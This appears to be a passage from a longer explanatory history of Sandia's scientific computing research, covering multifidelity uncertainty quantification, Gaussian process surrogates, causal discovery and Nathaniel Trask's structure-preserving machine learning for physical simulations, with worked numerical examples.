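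Suppose 50 runs of the accurate model give a mean of 412 degrees. A faster, less accurate model gives a mean of 400 for the same 50 sets of inputs and 394 for 1,000 sets. According to the faster model, the original 50 sets give temperatures about 6 degrees above average, so with a weight of 1 the estimate drops to 406. The faster model runs 12 degrees colder than the accurate one, but this doesn't affect the estimate because only the difference between the faster model's two means enters the formula.

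What matters is whether the two models rise and fall together. If c is the correlation between them, the best weight multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − c²(1 − 1/r)

This follows from a more general result in *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (2018), which Eldred co-wrote with Gorodetsky, Geraci and colleagues. The c² is the share of the accurate model's variation that the faster model can account for. The 1/r appears because the faster model's mean is still an estimate.

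Take N = 50 and r = 20, and let a cheap run cost a hundredth of an accurate one. The 1,000 cheap runs then cost as much as 10 accurate ones, for a total of 60. The benefit depends heavily on c:

| Correlation between the models | Variance multiplied by | Accurate runs needed alone for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.069 | 726 |
| 0.95 | 0.143 | 351 |
| 0.80 | 0.392 | 128 |
| 0.50 | 0.763 | 66 |
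| 0 | 1 | 50 |

When the two models have a correlation of 0.95, a computing budget equal to 60 accurate runs gives an estimate as precise as 351 accurate runs alone would. At a correlation of 0.5, the same budget is equivalent to only 66 runs, which hardly justifies building a second model. Below about 0.42, the team would get a more precise estimate by using the whole budget for accurate runs.

In the workshop slides *Multilevel / Multifidelity Sampling and Emulation for Forward UQ*, Eldred, Geraci and colleagues (2019) reported that using a model that takes little computation cut the variance of a jet nozzle's thrust estimate by 91%. The same model cut the variance of the mechanical stress estimate by only about 0.002%. After the team reformulated the model, the reduction for stress rose to 89%.

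Teams seldom know the correlations in advance, and the 2019 slides list this among the main challenges. Eldred's group starts with a small pilot batch, running every model on the same inputs to estimate the correlations. It then decides how many more runs each model should get, and repeats the calculation as results arrive. If the pilot batch is too large, the group can end up doing more high-accuracy runs than the final plan requires.

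Gorodetsky and colleagues also found a limit in earlier methods that combine several fast, approximate models. Adding models or runs cannot make those methods more accurate than using one such model whose mean is known exactly. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, the limit is the accuracy of about 513 runs of the accurate model. The paper's new estimators use all the approximate models together and can exceed that limit, in some cases by orders of magnitude. The method has spread beyond its inventors. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) includes it among current techniques and describes it as more general than its predecessors.

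Models that take little computing can also help to build a surrogate. Eldred's 2021 slides compare two ways of finding which inputs matter most for an underground nuclear waste repository. Training a surrogate on models of mixed accuracy took the equivalent of about 80 runs of the accurate model, while training one on the accurate model alone took 713 runs to get practically identical answers.

### Swiler's work on learned models

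Swiler has also worked on nuclear waste repositories. Much of her research concerns surrogates, which are models trained on simulation results. One common kind is the Gaussian process, which gives an error bar with each prediction. In *A Survey of Constrained Gaussian Process Regression* (2020), Swiler, Gulian and colleagues note that it often needs only tens to hundreds of simulation runs for training.

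A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs, and a formula called the kernel specifies how quickly the similarity fades as inputs move apart. Suppose outputs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a single training run gave 2. With a standard kernel, the prediction at distance d from that run is 2 × exp(−d²/2), and its standard deviation is the square root of 1 − exp(−d²). Half a unit away, the prediction is 1.76, give or take 0.47. Two units away, it is 0.27, give or take 0.99, which is little better than knowing the average. The accuracy of these error bars depends on the kernel, and Swiler and colleagues warn that the choice of kernel can change predictions profoundly.

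An ordinary Gaussian process can also predict impossible values, such as a negative chemical concentration. The survey compares ways to prevent this. One method stretches the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, fits the Gaussian process there and converts the predictions back, which keeps them within bounds. Other methods enforce a rule only at selected points, so predictions between those points can still break it. Constraints tend to make an already demanding calculation harder. The work in the main step grows with the cube of the number of training runs, so doubling the runs multiplies that work by eight.

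Swiler also worked on a project to speed up simulations of atoms. To find the forces between atoms accurately, physicists calculate how the electrons arrange themselves, using a method called density functional theory, which is far too slow for large groups of atoms. Sandia National Laboratories' *Accelerating multiscale materials modeling with machine learning* describes how the team trained a neural network to replace this calculation. The network learned from systems of 256 atoms and then predicted the total energy of systems with 100,000. In a direct comparison on 2,048 atoms of aluminium, its error in electron density was under 1%, and it ran about a thousand times faster. The comparison is strong evidence for aluminium at that size, but it doesn't directly test the 100,000-atom predictions. Several of Swiler's co-authors, including Siva Rajamanickam, later published the 2025 paper on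 MALA, the program that Gaudioso described to Congress.

Her paper on causal discovery addresses a different problem, how to find out what influences what from data alone. In *Space‐Time Causal Discovery in Earth System Science*, Nichol, Weylandt and colleagues (2025) introduced CaStLe, a method for data on a grid, such as a map of airborne particles. A grid of 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 series of measurements that might influence one another, and perhaps only 50 moments in time to learn from. CaStLe assumes that each cell depends only on itself and its eight neighbours one step earlier, and that the same rule holds everywhere. It can then pool the neighbourhoods of all 9,604 interior cells, which gives about 480,000 observations of a single nine-cell neighbourhood instead of 50 observations of the whole grid. Neighbourhoods overlap, so the real gain is smaller than this count suggests.

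The team applied CaStLe to simulations of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Nichol, Weylandt and colleagues (2026) report in *M-CaStLe*, a follow-up without Swiler, that CaStLe recovered patterns consistent with known stratospheric winds, while a standard method produced a dense tangle of links. But CaStLe relies on strict assumptions, and its single local rule no longer fits if a plume crosses two cells between measurements or moves differently over land and sea.

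### What the estimates can miss

Dakota's results depend on the distributions that engineers supply. If they assume that fires reach 1,000 degrees and real ones reach 1,200, more runs won't reveal the mistake. Measurements can help, because Bayesian methods narrow an assumed range to the values that best reproduce the data. Eldred's team did this for the wake behind a wind turbine, using data from a more detailed simulation instead of measurements. Engineers who know very little about an input can give Dakota just a lowest and a highest value, without saying which values in between are likelier, but those limits still have to be right.

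A simulation may also use the wrong equations. Dakota can treat the choice of equations as another source of uncertainty, and Eldred's group has run the outer loop over three versions of a turbulence model. The resulting range covers only the versions included. Multifidelity methods do not correct for wrong equations, because they estimate the average output of the high-fidelity model. The 351 runs estimate that average accurately, but only experiments can show whether the model matches the world.

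The amount of computation also becomes a problem when there are many inputs. A polynomial surrogate with 80 inputs has 3,321 terms if it includes squares and products of pairs, 91,881 at the next order and 1,929,501 at the one after that. Random sampling avoids this growth because its accuracy does not depend on the number of inputs, but it converges slowly. Eldred, Swiler and colleagues described a compromise in their 2014 overview. They assume that most terms hardly matter and use an algorithm to search for the few that do. On one test function, adapting the list of candidate terms during the search cut the error roughly tenfold with the same simulation runs. The method works less well when many terms each have a small effect.

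### Trusting machine learning

In his 2021 slides, Eldred calls machine learning "the new wild-west" and says that people in the Department of Energy generally recognised the need to use it with care. Under the heading "trustworthy AI/ML", he proposes adding neural networks to multifidelity methods as extra models. This is attractive because, in the simple estimator, a network that is always 12 degrees too low does no harm, and one that correlates poorly with the accurate model gets a weight near zero. But the team has to check the network against runs of the accurate model that were not used to train it, or the network will look better than it is.

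Swiler and colleagues warned in their survey that a learned model may behave in physically impossible ways under conditions outside its training data. She and Eldred had raised a similar concern earlier, in a 2006 paper with two colleagues on the "promise and peril" of using surrogates to quantify uncertainty. All these remarks predate ChatGPT and concern models of physical systems. Eldred's main safeguard is to keep comparing the learned model with a trusted simulation. Swiler and her survey colleagues put more weight on constraining what the model can predict, which Nathaniel Trask aims to do by building physical laws into its structure.

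## Nathaniel Trask on building physical laws into machine learning

Nathaniel Trask came to machine learning from simulation. He studied mathematics and mechanical engineering at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and earned a doctorate in applied mathematics at Brown in 2016. He then spent two years at Sandia as a postdoctoral fellow and joined the research staff in 2018. Many of his early papers were on simulation methods that don't use a mesh.

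In 2020 he won an early career award from the Department of Energy, worth at least $500,000 a year for five years. Sandia Lab News' *Basic laws of physics spruce up machine learning* described his plan to build the conservation of mass, momentum and energy into neural networks. Boise State University's *Structure preserving model discovery with scientific machine learning*, a notice for a talk from his later Sandia years, says he led a group doing this. By then he was also deputy director of SEA-CROGS, a Department of Energy centre for machine learning on physical systems.

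Trask had moved to the University of Pennsylvania as an associate professor by 30 July 2024, when the university published an article about him, *Pushing the Limits of Scientific Discovery with Machine Learning* (Pappas, 2024). He praised Sandia's experimental facilities but said that "universities are a better place to perform risky research and rapidly develop new ideas". He wanted to build "self-driving labs", in which AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. A paper from February 2026 still listed Sandia as his second affiliation, but one from June listed only Pennsylvania.

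### Penalties and built-in laws

Trask wants machine learning models to satisfy physical laws however little data they train on, because of how Sandia would use them. In the slides *Convergent and structure preserving architectures for SciML*, Trask (2021) wrote that "Extreme/high-risk scenarios require prediction guarantees!" His examples included circuits that have to survive radiation and materials under extreme pressure. Data is scarce in these cases because each training example may need an experiment or a long simulation. Engineers also connect the learned model to other programs. If a model of one component loses a little heat or electric charge, the models of neighbouring components start from the wrong values.

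Physics-informed neural networks, the best known way of combining physics with machine learning, handle the laws differently. Training adjusts the network to minimise a total of two terms:

loss = mismatch with the data + λ × violation of the equations

The number λ sets how heavily a violation counts. Suppose 10 litres of water went into a sealed tank, but a noisy gauge reads 10.4. A model that minimises (u − 10.4)² + λ(u − 10)² gives 10.2 litres if λ is 1, 10.04 if λ is 9 and 10.004 if λ is 99. As λ grows, the answer gets closer to 10 but never reaches it. Even with perfect data, when the two terms no longer conflict, some violation remains because training usually stops a little short of the minimum.

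In *Physics-informed graph neural nets*, Trask (2020) told his audience that the method "actually works" and credited it with many first results. He objected that enforcing several laws requires several penalty weights, which make the network hard to train and its stability hard to prove. He has worked with George Karniadakis, who helped develop physics-informed networks. Their review with two colleagues, *Scalable algorithms for physics-informed neural and graph networks* (2022), covers both penalties and exact constraints.

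### Flows between cells

Like the partitioning methods that Hendrickson worked on, Trask's models treat an object as a graph of cells with links between neighbours. A neural network predicts how much flows across each link, and the program then subtracts that amount from one cell and adds it to the other.

Suppose three cells hold 5, 3 and 2 units of heat. The network predicts that 0.7 flows from the first to the second and 0.2 from the third to the second, which leaves 4.3, 3.9 and 1.8. The total is still 10. If the true flows were 0.4 and 0.1, the correct values would be 4.6, 3.5 and 1.9, so the predicted total is right even though the prediction for each cell is wrong.

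An ordinary network that predicts each cell directly might give 4.7, 3.5 and 1.9. These values are much more accurate, but they total 10.1, so the network has created 0.1 units of heat from nothing. If it adds that much at each of a hundred steps, the total doubles to 20. In Trask's kind of model, the total can change only through the outer boundary or through a source that the model includes.

In *Enforcing exact physics in scientific machine learning*, Trask, Huang and Hu (2020) extended the idea to other laws, including those of magnetism, and called the result a data-driven exterior calculus. Exterior calculus is a branch of mathematics that treats the gradient, curl and divergence, the basic operations on physical fields, as versions of one operation. On a graph, the gradient is the difference between the values at the two ends of a link. The curl adds up link values around a triangle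 of cells, and the divergence adds up the flows in and out of one cell.

The curl of a gradient is always zero. If the cells holding 5, 3 and 2 all touch, the differences around the triangle are −2, −1 and 3, which add up to zero, as they would for any three values. A similar identity means that magnetic field lines never start or stop, and simulations of electromagnetism can go badly wrong if they violate it even slightly.

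A graph records which cells touch, but not their size, their shape or what they are made of. A conventional simulation gets this information from its mesh and its material data. Trask and colleagues learn it as sets of positive weights, B₀, B₁ and B₂. If G is the plain gradient and C the plain curl, the learned versions are B₁GB₀⁻¹ and B₂CB₁⁻¹. Applying the second after the first gives

B₂CB₁⁻¹ × B₁GB₀⁻¹ = B₂(CG)B₀⁻¹ = 0

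The B₁ terms cancel and CG is zero, so the identity holds for any weights that training produces.

A neural network then adds a correction to the rule that relates flows to differences between cells, but leaves the conservation equation unchanged. The team proved that the model's equations have exactly one solution if εL is less than 1, where ε is the size of the correction and L is the most the network's output can change per unit change in its input. At every training step, the program solves the model's equations with the current weights, works out how the error depends on the weights and adjusts them. Because the program solves the equations each time, even a badly trained model conserves what it should, to within rounding error.

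One of the paper's tests simulated flow through a square of porous material with a round patch of different permeability. The training data came from a 50-by-50 mesh, which the team merged into as few as nine cells with METIS, a graph partitioning program. Trask's 2020 slides compare a model of this kind with a conventional method on grids of 4, 25 and 100 cells. The learned model matched the true pressure more closely, but it had the advantage of having trained on the detailed solution.

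Trask's group also tested its approach on a diode, a problem closer to Sandia's needs. Circuit designers represent each device with a few simple equations, and Trask said in 2021 that developing these for one semiconductor device could take a decade. The usual diode equations can be tuned to match the device at low or high voltage, but not both. The group trained a model on detailed simulations and reported that it was accurate over fifteen orders of magnitude. Engineers could then use the model in Xyce, Sandia's circuit simulator.

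### What conservation leaves open

A model can obey conservation laws exactly and still make poor predictions. In *Structure-Preserving Digital Twins via Conditional Neural Whitney Forms*, Kinch, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) tested a newer design on an electric charge inside a disc with a conducting edge. In this design, a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, determines the cells as well as the flows. The cells can overlap, and they shift as the charge moves. The researchers used a standard simulation on a mesh of 1,550 points as the reference.

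The median error was 2.05% over 640 random positions of the charge, and the prediction could be poor close to the charge. Yet the electric flux through the edge, which depends only on the size of the charge, was correct to within rounding error every time. Checking only the flux would not have revealed the model's errors.

An engineer therefore also needs an error estimate. *Structure-Preserving Neural Surrogates with Tractable Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Propp and colleagues, including Trask, 2026) replaces the neural network on each link with a Gaussian process, the method Swiler surveyed, which gives each prediction an error bar. In the three-cell example, the predicted flows might be 0.7 ± 0.1 and 0.2 ± 0.05. If those errors are independent, the cells hold 4.3 ± 0.1, 3.9 ± 0.11 and 1.8 ± 0.05. The total is exactly 10, with no error bar, because an error in a flow adds to one cell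 what it takes from another.

Gaussian processes work best with few inputs and little data, and reducing a large mesh to a few cells creates those conditions. The team trains the processes together and requires exact conservation in every cell. A formula then gives the uncertainty in the flow through the object's boundary. In the paper's diode example, this is an error bar on the current at each voltage, and the paper shows how to use these estimates to find the range of inputs over which the model is trustworthy. As with Swiler's surrogates, the estimates depend on the choice of kernel and cannot reveal a mistake in the training simulation.

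Trask's larger aim is to build digital twins, models that use new data from a particular real system to keep their predictions up to date. A probabilistic twin also gives error bars for its predictions. In *A data-driven exterior calculus for probabilistic digital twins*, Trask described twins of whole devices, assembled from models of their parts, and argued that the connections between the parts had to preserve physical laws. He reported that eight learned cells had replaced a 5.89-million-element simulation of a battery electrode, with an error of about 0.1%.

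Kinch and colleagues also built a twin for a rack of six lithium-ion battery modules, one of which is overheating. They ran 25 simulations with different temperatures and fluid viscosities, each taking about 86,400 processor-hours. The trained model predicts the average flow of hot gas in under a second, with errors below 10% for every flow variable. Conventional models of average turbulent flow are often accurate only to within a factor of two, according to the paper.

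The paper also reports a speedup of 311 million times, calculated by dividing the processor time of one simulation by one second. This figure leaves out the 2.16 million processor-hours spent on the training simulations. It also compares different outputs, since the simulations follow the turbulence through time while the model predicts only its average. The speed is still useful because a cooling system has to respond long before a full simulation could finish. In a working twin, a sensor would supply the battery's temperature. The 25 cases were all simulated, so they are weak evidence of how the model would perform in a real fire or with a faulty sensor.

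### Could more data replace the structure?

A large, flexible model with enough data might learn conservation well enough for practical purposes. It could also fit behaviour that a built-in rule excludes. If heat leaks through a wall that Trask's model treats as sealed, the model will still count the lost heat as part of the system unless its designer adds a term for the leak. Building in the laws also takes more computation, because the program has to solve a set of equations for each prediction.

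Shaffer, Koohy and colleagues (2026) accept part of this case in *Structure-Preserving Learning Improves Geometry Generalization in Neural PDEs*, noting that learned models already give fast predictions in weather forecasting and protein science, where data is plentiful. But they argue that engineering data is sparse and costly, and that designers usually want predictions for shapes nobody has simulated yet.

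The paper, which Trask co-wrote, tests a model called Geo-NeW against more flexible networks. For the hardest test, the team trained each model on fluid flowing past up to three round obstacles in a square. They then tried it on regions up to five times as long, with up to six obstacles, some of them square, and a sloping step. The table gives the average error for this and five other tests:

| Test | Geo-NeW | Best flexible network |
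|---|---|---|
| Flow through pipes | 0.11% | 0.38% |
| Stretched material with a cavity | 0.35% | 0.50% |
| Air around a wing section | 0.82% | 0.41% |
| Flow past obstacles, published benchmark | 1.10% | 0.63% |
| Flow past obstacles, new data, familiar shapes | 1.93% | 3.11% |
| Flow past obstacles, new data, unfamiliar shapes | 42.2% | 83.1% |

The flexible networks did clearly better on two of the tests, both on shapes similar to those in training. Geo-NeW's lead in percentage points was largest on unfamiliar shapes, but its error there was 42%, too high to be useful for design. When the team kept the region at its original length and changed only the obstacles and the step, the errors were 7.87% for Geo-NeW and 13.1% for its nearest competitor.

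It is hard to tell how much of this lead comes from conservation, because Geo-NeW also matches the boundary conditions exactly and receives detailed information about the mesh, while the competitors mostly receive point positions. Shaffer and colleagues partly separated these effects by giving a plain network the same mesh information. Its error on familiar shapes fell from 8.82% to 7.21%, still above Geo-NeW's 5.17%. This supports building in the laws, but the paper does not make the same comparison for the unfamiliar flow shapes, where the lead was largest.

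The experiment also did not test the strongest form of the opposing case. The competitors trained on the same modest datasets as Geo-NeW, and none was a very large model already trained on many kinds of physics. All the problems were two-dimensional and did not change over time. For now, the evidence favours built-in laws where data is scarce and the shapes are new, but it does not show what effect much more data would have.

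The two approaches also overlap. Shaffer and colleagues want to build general "foundation models" for physics, and Geo-NeW uses transformers to determine its cells and flows.

### Scientific machine learning at Sandia after Trask

Sandia National Laboratories' *Scientific Machine Learning* describes the mission of the CCR's department for this field as the research, development and application of AI for scientific and engineering problems. The page describes the department as well known for design optimisation, uncertainty quantification, sensitivity analysis and working backwards from measurements to their causes, but does not list structure-preserving models. Most of these strengths are closer to Swiler and Eldred's work on Dakota than to Trask's work.

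James Stewart described a similar history at a conference in August 2024, soon after Trask's move. In his abstract, *Scientific Machine Learning at Sandia*, Stewart (2024) wrote that the Center's research builds on its "legacy of algorithms and high-performance software for optimization and uncertainty quantification". He listed applications in materials, 3D printing, plasmas and Earth systems, and called credibility and trust central themes, much as Gaudioso had in Congress two months earlier. He named no individual researchers. The conference was about uncertainty quantification, his old department's subject, so he had reason to emphasise the Center's work on it. He had praised the creativity and mathematical depth of Trask's work when Trask won the 2020 award.

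Structure-preserving research continued at Sandia. The clearest example is Anthony Gruber, who held a fellowship there from 2022 to 2024 and then joined the permanent staff. Gruber writes in *Gruber CV* that Trask's early career award paid for part of the fellowship and that he now works in the computational mathematics group. In a 2025 version, *Gruber CV 2025*, he lists Trask as one of three advisers and structure-preserving methods as an emphasis of his current research. The battery work also involved both institutions, with three Sandia co-authors and training data from a Sandia fluid simulator.

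Trask had a large part in this research, which extended an older tradition of simulation methods that preserve physical structure. Pavel Bochev, a Sandia colleague and another of Gruber's advisers, co-edited a book on such methods in 2007, nine years before Trask arrived. Trask, Andy Huang of Sandia and Xiaozhe Hu of Tufts University added a way to learn the missing weights and flow laws from data. Huang also led the project on semiconductor models. Jonas Actor of Sandia was first author of the 2024 paper that introduced learned, overlapping cells, which Kinch and colleagues later built on.
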